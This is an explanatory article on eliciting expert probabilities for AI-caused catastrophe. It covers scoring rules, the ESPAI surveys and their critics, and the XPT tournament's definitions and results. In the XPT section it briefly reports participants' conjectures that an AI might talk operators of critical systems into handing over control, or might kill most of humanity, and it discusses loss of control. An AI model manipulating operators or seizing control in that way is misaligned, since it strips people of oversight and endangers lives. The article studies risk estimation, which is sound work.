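# How to elicit expert probabilities for extreme AI catastrophes

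## What it means to give a probability for an AI catastrophe that has never happened

Expert elicitation is a procedure for getting people who know a subject to state their beliefs as probabilities. Analysts use it when past records are too limited to estimate a probability from. Researchers have used it to ask how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

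In one survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the organisers asked the same people again in a different format, the median was 1 in 15 million. One of the organisers discusses the survey in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

The second figure is smaller by a factor of 750,000. Whether readers should give either figure any weight depends on what such a probability measures and whether anyone can check it.

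### Probability as a degree of belief

The most familiar probabilities are frequencies, meaning the share of cases in a well-defined set that turn out a given way. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly risk of death in the United States at 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes, and anyone with the death records can repeat the calculation. There are no such records for a cyberattack that leaves the whole country defenceless, but an analyst can still judge from the evidence how strongly to believe that one will happen. A number for the strength of that belief is a subjective probability.

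The standard precise definition of a degree of belief comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 5% regards 5 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

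Beliefs of this kind have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a punter gives one horse a 20% chance of winning, a second horse 30%, and "one or the other" 40%. A bookmaker can sell the punter a ticket on each horse that pays £1 if it wins, for 50 pence in total, buy the combined £1 ticket from the punter for 40 pence, and keep 10 pence whichever horse wins. The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that if a person's beliefs break the rules of probability, their choices will depend on the wording of the options, which he called absurd. The respondents in Karger's survey were similarly inconsistent. Their answers implied that a ticket paying £1 on extinction was worth 5 pence in one format and less than a hundred-thousandth of a penny in the other.

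Coherence is a weak test, however. Two experts can both have consistent beliefs even if one puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.1% and the other at 25%. To prefer one estimate over the other, an outsider needs evidence about similar events or about the experts themselves.

Using words instead of numbers can also mislead, because readers may not interpret the words as the writer intended. Mellers and colleagues give the example of the American plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success and wrote that it had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy reportedly took to mean better odds.

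### The missing base rate

Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. AI catastrophes have no direct base rate. None has happened yet, but that is weak evidence about future risk, because the worry is about systems more capable than any built so far.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how reliably past cases predict them. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, but that is accurate enough to sell insurance. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, though forecasters could still compare it with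 past failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases are an even less reliable guide to human extinction from AI than to any of these events.

With no past AI catastrophes to count, people most often reason by analogy. Forecasters have compared AI extinction with the extinction of animal species, AI's economic effects with the Industrial Revolution, and AI accidents with past accidents that killed many people. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) works through a set of such comparisons for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The starting probability of AGI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combined and interpreted the comparisons. Freitas Groff concludes that they give non-speculative grounds for concern, but that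 most of them do not support a probability of doom above 50%. These conclusions are useful, but the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these comparisons bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Forecasters can sometimes use a model to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has no historical record. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their sizes to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, to estimate the energy needed to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Several forecasters have tried to predict when AGI will arrive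 by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but they have to guess how much the brain uses. Even if they guessed correctly, they still wouldn't know whether people could control AGI.

That leaves argument, which most published estimates rest on. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger's organisation, ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts). Participants wrote out their reasons and tried for months to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read those reasons and found few quantitative models and much conjecture, for example that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The middle half of the AI experts'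 final probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates should not guide public policy, though they accept that one can in principle assign a probability to a unique event. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful, including for policy. Karger argues more modestly that officials who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter, and that a written number lets others see and dispute that assumption. This seems right, and it is a reason to ask for a number, but it doesn't establish how much to trust that number.

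### Calibration and the Brier score

If the reasons behind a forecast are not enough to judge it by, we might be able to judge it by the forecaster's record. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. In Ramsey's example, the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

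Calibration alone does not make a good forecaster. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated and of little help to anyone choosing a coat. Tournament organisers therefore grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − x)²

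Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible. (Some authors add the matching term for the opposite outcome, which doubles every figure. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, use a scale from 0 to 2 for this reason.)

Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who put that at 40% scores 0.16 if he stays and 0.36 if he goes. To see why honesty pays, let q be the forecaster's true belief. The score she expects from stating p is

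q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 40%, she expects a score of 0.24 if she reports 40%, 0.28 if she reports 60%, and 0.40 if she reports zero.

The method works well for ordinary political questions. The Good Judgment Project, described by Mellers and colleagues, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events between 2011 and 2015. Each year it labeled the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and they stayed accurate in later years, which luck would not explain.

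### Why scoring fails in the tail

Extinction by 2100 is a tail event, an outcome that people judge very unlikely and very severe, with few or no past cases. If one forecaster gives such an event 5%, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the forecasts differ by a factor of 50. On the Assad question, by comparison, the scores for forecasts of 40% and 60% differed by 0.20.

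Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock instead recommend a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is more sensitive at low probabilities, and a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then occurs scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset. But the heavy penalties apply only if the rare event occurs. If it does not, the two forecasters above score −0.051 and −0.001, and one such result is still very little evidence for judging them.

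Having more resolved questions makes a low probability easier to test, but it takes many of them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 comparable events a 1% probability. If that is correct, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. If the true probability is 0.1%, the chance is about 74%. An unbroken run of non-events therefore counts seriously against the 1% forecast only after about 300 questions. The number needed is roughly three divided by the probability being tested, so it would take 3,000 questions to cast similar doubt on a forecast of 0.1%, and 45 million for a forecast of 1 in 15 million.

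An ordinary track record provides little evidence of how well a forecaster judges very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, an organiser would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. The 1% floor affects only one question in a hundred and worsens the score on that question only slightly, so chance variation on the other ninety-nine hides the difference.

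Their inference that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tail risks is too strong. The difficulty comes largely from the mixture of questions, and a test made up entirely of rare events with known frequencies would need far fewer questions. Karger suggests using causes of death such as lightning or a falling fridge. Skill at estimating those may not carry over to AI, and Karger said in 2024 that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events.

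The XPT offers a direct check on whether ordinary accuracy helps. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Participants' accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the better short-range forecasters were not consistently more or less worried.

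Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes an argument from some advocates of precaution that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat the smaller figure as the larger. The regulator would then guard against a risk a thousand times greater than the one stated.

Extinction adds an obstacle that more data can't remove, because nobody can be paid or graded afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. Such a bet is worthless to the person who makes it, whatever the odds, so de Finetti's definition fails if read literally. One fix is to ask people what price they would consider fair, without anyone placing the bet. This gives the number a meaning, but forecasters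 still have no reward for getting it right. Organisers have tried paying forecasters to predict one another's answers. Those predictions can be graded within days, but the grades measure agreement between people rather than accuracy about extinction.

### Median and mean

Published figures usually combine many experts' answers into one number, and the method of combining them can change the result by a factor of ten. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median, or middle answer, is 1%, while the mean, or average, is 9.3%.

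If the most worried expert moves from 40% to 90%, the median stays at 1% and the mean rises to 19.3%. If the least worried expert drops from 0.1% to one in a million, the median is still 1% and the mean falls by only 0.02 percentage points. The mean therefore depends mostly on the highest answers and barely reflects disagreement among the low ones. The median is only the middle answer, so it doesn't show how far the others are from it.

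In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) reports that extreme errors appeared so common in a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes that an average might never converge, however many experts joined. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far one forecast can move the average, but a handful of people can still determine it.

### The decisions to make

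Anyone who wants to elicit a probability for an AI catastrophe has to decide the following, roughly in this order:

1. What counts as the catastrophe, what part AI must play in it, and by what date.
2. Whether people answer in percentages or odds, and what the answer box allows.
3. Whether to ask for the whole probability at once or for a chain of steps.
4. Which scenarios and early signs to ask about alongside it.
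5. How to train the experts, and which questions with known answers to test them on.
6. Whom to ask, whether they may confer, and how to combine what they say.
7. Which figures to publish, and which decisions they are good enough to inform.

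## What surveys of AI researchers ask about "extremely bad" outcomes, and what they found

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research organisation AI Impacts asks people who publish AI research when machines will reach various abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round led to headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes these headlines and the objections of several researchers. The respondents had answered vaguer questions than the headlines implied, and they disagreed widely.

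### Who answered

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For 2023, they tried to invite everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people, but about 1,600 of the addresses failed. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. In 2022, they had invited only a random half of the researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17%) took part.

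The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. The organisers offered $50 to one small test group and nothing to another. Because the paid group replied much more often, the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They estimated that a typical respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey.

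To cover many topics in that time, the organisers gave each person a random set of questions, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. The people who answered a given question should therefore resemble the whole sample, apart from chance differences. The organisers could also word a question in several ways and compare the answers. For example, they asked some people how likely a milestone was by a fixed year, and others by what year its probability would reach a fixed level.

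### The five boxes

Everyone got one question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the average answers from 2022:

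| Overall effect on humanity | Mean probability, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% |
| On balance bad | 17% |
| More or less neutral | 18% |
| On balance good | 26% |
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% |

The answers assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and who assigns 10% to the "extremely bad" outcome, believes there is a 5% chance that HLMI will arrive and turn out extremely badly. Offering five outcome categories may also raise the probability people give to whichever outcome they find least likely.

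In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The median probability that respondents gave to the "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is the middle respondent's estimate, not the share of researchers who expect a disaster. Although the median stayed the same, the distribution of answers changed considerably. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who gave this outcome a probability of 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

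The median didn't reflect either change because so many people near the middle give the same round number. In 2023, about 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. The median stays at or above 5% but below 10% as long as more than half of respondents give at least 5% and fewer than half give at least 10%. In 2022, about 48% gave at least 10%, so the median would have doubled if a few more people had answered 10%.

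The fall between 2022 and 2023 in the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome is too large to be sampling error. The wider choice of venues in 2023 does not seem to explain it, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that sample held much the same views as the other respondents. Over the same period, the year by which respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047.

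### Three questions about extinction

Because "extremely bad" could mean many things, AI Impacts added two questions in 2022 that explicitly mention extinction, and a third in 2023. Each asks "What probability do you put on" some cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ only in the cause and the time limit. Each respondent saw one of the three, near the end of the survey.

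| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median for the control question is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd, because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction (people could also use AI to build a weapon), so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined.

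This does not prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the two questions went to separate random groups. People favour 5% and 10% over the numbers in between, so a group's median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes half. That share differed by only four percentage points between the two groups, but it was just under half in one and just over half in the other. Even if each AI researcher would give the same answer to both questions, random groups of these sizes would differ by that much about one time in ten.

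There may be a real effect as well. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, although only 149 and 162 people answered. Perhaps a named cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. To test whether the effect is real, an organiser could ask the same people both questions, or use larger groups and report the whole spread of answers as well as the medians.

The share of people giving a probability of 10% or more was six percentage points lower when the question had a 100-year limit. A lower share is what we should expect, since a catastrophe within a century cannot be more likely than one at any time. The medians were the same with and without the limit, so comparing only the medians would miss this difference.

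The answers to the five-box question are better evidence of individual inconsistency, because the same people also answered one of the extinction questions. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the worst box 10% or more, but 47% of those who saw the first extinction question gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment. So at least roughly one in eleven of them must have put 10% or more on extinction or disempowerment after putting less than 10% on all extremely bad outcomes together. The means differ even more, proportionally. The mean for the worst box was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the first extinction question.

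Many respondents probably gave a higher number when they had to state one probability than when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Such answers could be consistent if a respondent thought that AI would be more dangerous without ever reaching HLMI, or that permanent disempowerment would not be extremely bad, but these explanations seem less likely.

### What "extremely bad" covers

The worst outcome category lists human extinction as an example, and respondents had to decide for themselves what else belonged there. One respondent might include a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, while another might count only extinction. Many respondents worried about outcomes short of extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven specific scenarios, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern.

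Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argued in 2023 that much of the probability in the "extremely bad" category refers to disasters on the scale of extinction, because questions naming extinction had produced medians of 5% and 10%, no lower than the category's median. This is weak evidence. The median can stay at 5% even when a 100-year limit is added to a question, so similar medians don't show that two questions describe the same outcomes.

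Grace was more cautious in her October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts, where she lists uncertainty about what experts have in mind among the survey's main limitations. The extinction questions don't remove this uncertainty, because they also include disempowerment. AI Impacts worded them that way to capture any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about those. She accepts that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction", as the headlines did, can be misleading.

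XPT participants estimated the probability of extinction alone by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The narrower outcome may be one reason these figures are lower than the ESPAI's, but the XPT's organisers also recruited participants differently and gave them far longer to think.

### Criticisms of the sample

Only about a quarter of respondents answered the extinction question with the 100-year limit, because the other three quarters were randomly assigned one of the other two versions. Some critics misunderstood this and believed that many respondents had skipped the extinction questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. Even in a worst case that Grace works through, where the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out and another 5% skipped the question,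 the median would still be 5%.

The 85% of researchers who never replied are a more serious concern. The 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. But the sample could still be biased if willingness to reply depends on opinion.

Some researchers decline to take part because they object to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who were not taking part to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace infers that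 such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high, and she expects them to have little effect on the results.

A rough calculation supports her, but only narrowly. It assumes that a tenth of the non-respondents are objectors who would have given the worst box less than 5%, and that the rest would have answered as the respondents did. About 53% of all the researchers would then give at least 5%, compared with 58% of the respondents, and the median would not change. The median would drop below 5% if objectors made up more than about a sixth of the non-respondents, and twelve replies are far too few to tell whether their share is a tenth or a sixth.

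The opposite worry is that people who already fear AI were keener to take part. Grace thinks they probably were, but that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She found that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among those who had thought about the subject "a little" (for example, it had come up in conversation a few times) or "very little" (for example, they could not remember thinking about it).

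This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5% median. It also makes the figure less authoritative, because someone who can't remember thinking about a question has little expertise on it. People who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. They may have learned something the others had not, or taken up the subject because it already worried them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests how high the answers can be when respondents select themselves. People who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the ESPAI before the discussion began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap between their answers and those in the ESPAI, because the question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges to choose from, and the event took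 place more than two years after the survey.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that a survey sent by unsolicited email would mostly attract junior researchers with time to spare. She was partly right. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who replied gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%, about the same as the 58% of respondents overall. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their field, so their median must have been below 5%.

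Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also somewhat less likely to take part. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for graduates from Europe and North America, so a more representative sample might have produced slightly higher estimates.

Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. Expanding the survey from two venues to six hardly changed the results, but this doesn't answer her objection, because none of the four new venues specialises in ethics.

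### Criticisms of the funding and the questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Some researchers suspect that this influenced the questions. Grace replies that she has little reason to please any particular funder because money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the funding went to paying respondents to reduce bias. An outlook shared with the funders could still affect which questions the organisers think worth asking. But they preregistered the 2023 analysis and published the full questions and anonymised data, so it would be hard to slant the results unnoticed.

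Dietterich's main complaint about the wording is that some questions tell respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. This criticism is fair when people quote the five-box result without mentioning that it assumes HLMI. It applies less to the extinction questions, which do not mention HLMI and whose medians are no lower.

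Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions do not specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what the AI could do. The first extinction question specifies none of this. The second mentions a loss of control without describing how it would happen, and only the third has a time limit. Two respondents who answer 5% may therefore be thinking of quite different events.

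Grace points out that the survey did not present AI only as an extinction threat. Half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She also told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk.

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their figures. Grace largely agrees that individual forecasts are unreliable. One sign of this is that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The two questions had different introductions, which may explain part of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

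Her defence is that rough guesses are enough for some purposes. The survey shows, for example, that some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk, which people used to deny. This is convincing whether the true median is 2%, 5% or 10%. But a regulator who wanted to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake would need a much more exact figure.

### Other surveys of AI researchers

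The closest comparison with the ESPAI is a survey by Zhang and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In 2019 they wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. When asked a similar question about HLMI, respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome.

It is hard to say why the 2019 median was lower than 5%. The ESPAI drew on much the same group of researchers in 2022, and its median was 5% both before and after 2019, so any shift in opinion would have had to reverse. More likely explanations are differences in the wording, the preceding questions or the people who happened to reply. Because so many answers fall on a few round numbers, a fairly small change in the answers near the middle could lower the median this much.

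An earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, produced a much higher figure, but for two outcomes combined. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that the development of machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The mean probabilities for the corresponding outcomes in the 2022 ESPAI were 17% and 14%, which also add up to nearly a third.

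Other survey organisers have asked for opinions instead of probabilities. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part. A 2023 Generation Lab survey of 216 computer science professors found that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. These results are compatible with a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, because someone can be optimistic overall and still think a catastrophe is plausible.

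A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team asked an open question about what worried the researchers most and coded the thousands of answers by hand. Existential risk was the priority for 3% of the researchers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence against the view that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

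The UCL team asked for each person's greatest worry, so its result does not contradict the ESPAI. Someone who gives extinction a 5% probability may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. AI Impacts adds that the UCL survey had a 4% response rate and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms, so its sample is at least as open to doubt as the ESPAI's.

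AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results of the 2024 ESPAI. In July 2025, Grace wrote that they "should be out soon" in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and she was still promising them that October. More than a year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported 241 language models' answers to the first extinction question and still compared them with the researchers' 2023 answers.

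Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, and neither gives a probability of catastrophe. The latest such probabilities published from ESPAI date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

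## Defining the outcome: severity, cause and date

When a survey asks about an "extremely bad" outcome, as the ESPAI does, each respondent has to decide what that means. An organiser can avoid this by defining the event precisely enough that two readers who saw the same future would agree on whether it had happened. Forecasters call deciding whether the event happened "resolving" the question.

Ezra Karger said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of AI risk referred to anything from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction. The organisers gave participants three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe. An organiser has to decide how severe the outcome must be, what part AI must play in it, by what date it must happen, and what respondents should assume.

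### Severity in the XPT

In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, the same people made forecasts for two levels of severity, so the results give an idea of how much the choice of level matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts as participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but Hadshar's own table of results includes 88 superforecasters, so the first version must be right.

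Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. They then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster and expert teams so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words. On questions about 2050 and 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

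The final median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the AI experts' figure is four times as high for the first outcome as for the second, and the superforecasters' is nearly six times as high. Most people would call either outcome a catastrophe, so a headline about "the risk of an AI catastrophe" could accurately give 12% or 3% from the same thirty or so experts. Some participants explained the gap by arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them.

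The right threshold depends on what the estimate is for. A government planning for disasters would care about an event that killed 800 million people, ten times as many as the Second World War, even if humanity later recovered. Someone concerned with humanity's long-term future would care much more about whether it recovered. Setting the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors means that a judge does not have to establish that nobody is left alive.

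### What counts as caused by AI

The XPT's organisers also took care over causes in their nuclear questions. They asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons" rather than "nuclear war" so that nobody would have to decide which attacks amount to a war, and so that terrorist attacks would count. They did not ask about accidents at power stations, weapons tests or dirty bombs.

It may be much harder to say what AI contributed to a disaster than to recognise a nuclear explosion. Suppose terrorists use a chatbot to design a virus, a general launches missiles because an AI system misread the radar, or two countries go to war over the factories that make AI chips. One reader might blame AI for all of these and another for none. By 2100 AI will probably play some part in almost every war and laboratory, so a question about disasters "involving AI" could cover nearly any disaster.

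A stricter definition would count only deaths that would not have happened without the AI system. Applying it still takes judgement, but it excludes a war in which AI only helped with logistics. The question writer should also specify whether deliberate misuse counts. Otherwise, respondents who fear terrorists using AI and those who fear AI acting on its own may give probabilities for different events.

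If the question does not name a cause, readers can easily misinterpret the answers. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1%, up from their earlier 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecasts of AI extinction risk when they assume AGI, but the later question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

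However, the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. When the tournament asked about extinction from any cause by 2100, without assuming AGI, the medians were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The whole increase could therefore have come from not naming AI as the cause. The comparison is not exact, because participants may well have understood that the follow-up question was about AI, and the tournament's 6% came from experts in every field. Measuring how much the assumption of AGI matters would require asking the question again with AI named as the cause.

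### Dates and assumptions

The choice of date affects how far apart the AI experts and superforecasters appear. The experts' median probability of extinction or near-extinction is eight times the superforecasters' by 2100, 37 times by 2050 and 200 times by 2030. In a later study, worried participants and sceptics differed by a factor of 250 about catastrophe by 2100, but gave 40% and 30% for a wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may be about when the harm would occur.

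A fixed date is easy to check, but the period it covers gets shorter each time someone repeats the question. "By 2100" covered 78 years in 2022 and covers 74 now. "Within the next 100 years" always covers the same length of time, but answers given in different years refer to different periods.

The deadline can also depend on an event. For example, will_aldred (2024) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* Such a deadline helps separate how dangerous AGI would be from how soon it will arrive. But people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived will also disagree about when the five years end.

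This kind of question also assumes that AGI will arrive, much as the ESPAI's five-box question assumes HLMI. An organiser who asks respondents to make an assumption should also ask how likely they think that assumption is to be true.

### Catastrophes that most people survive

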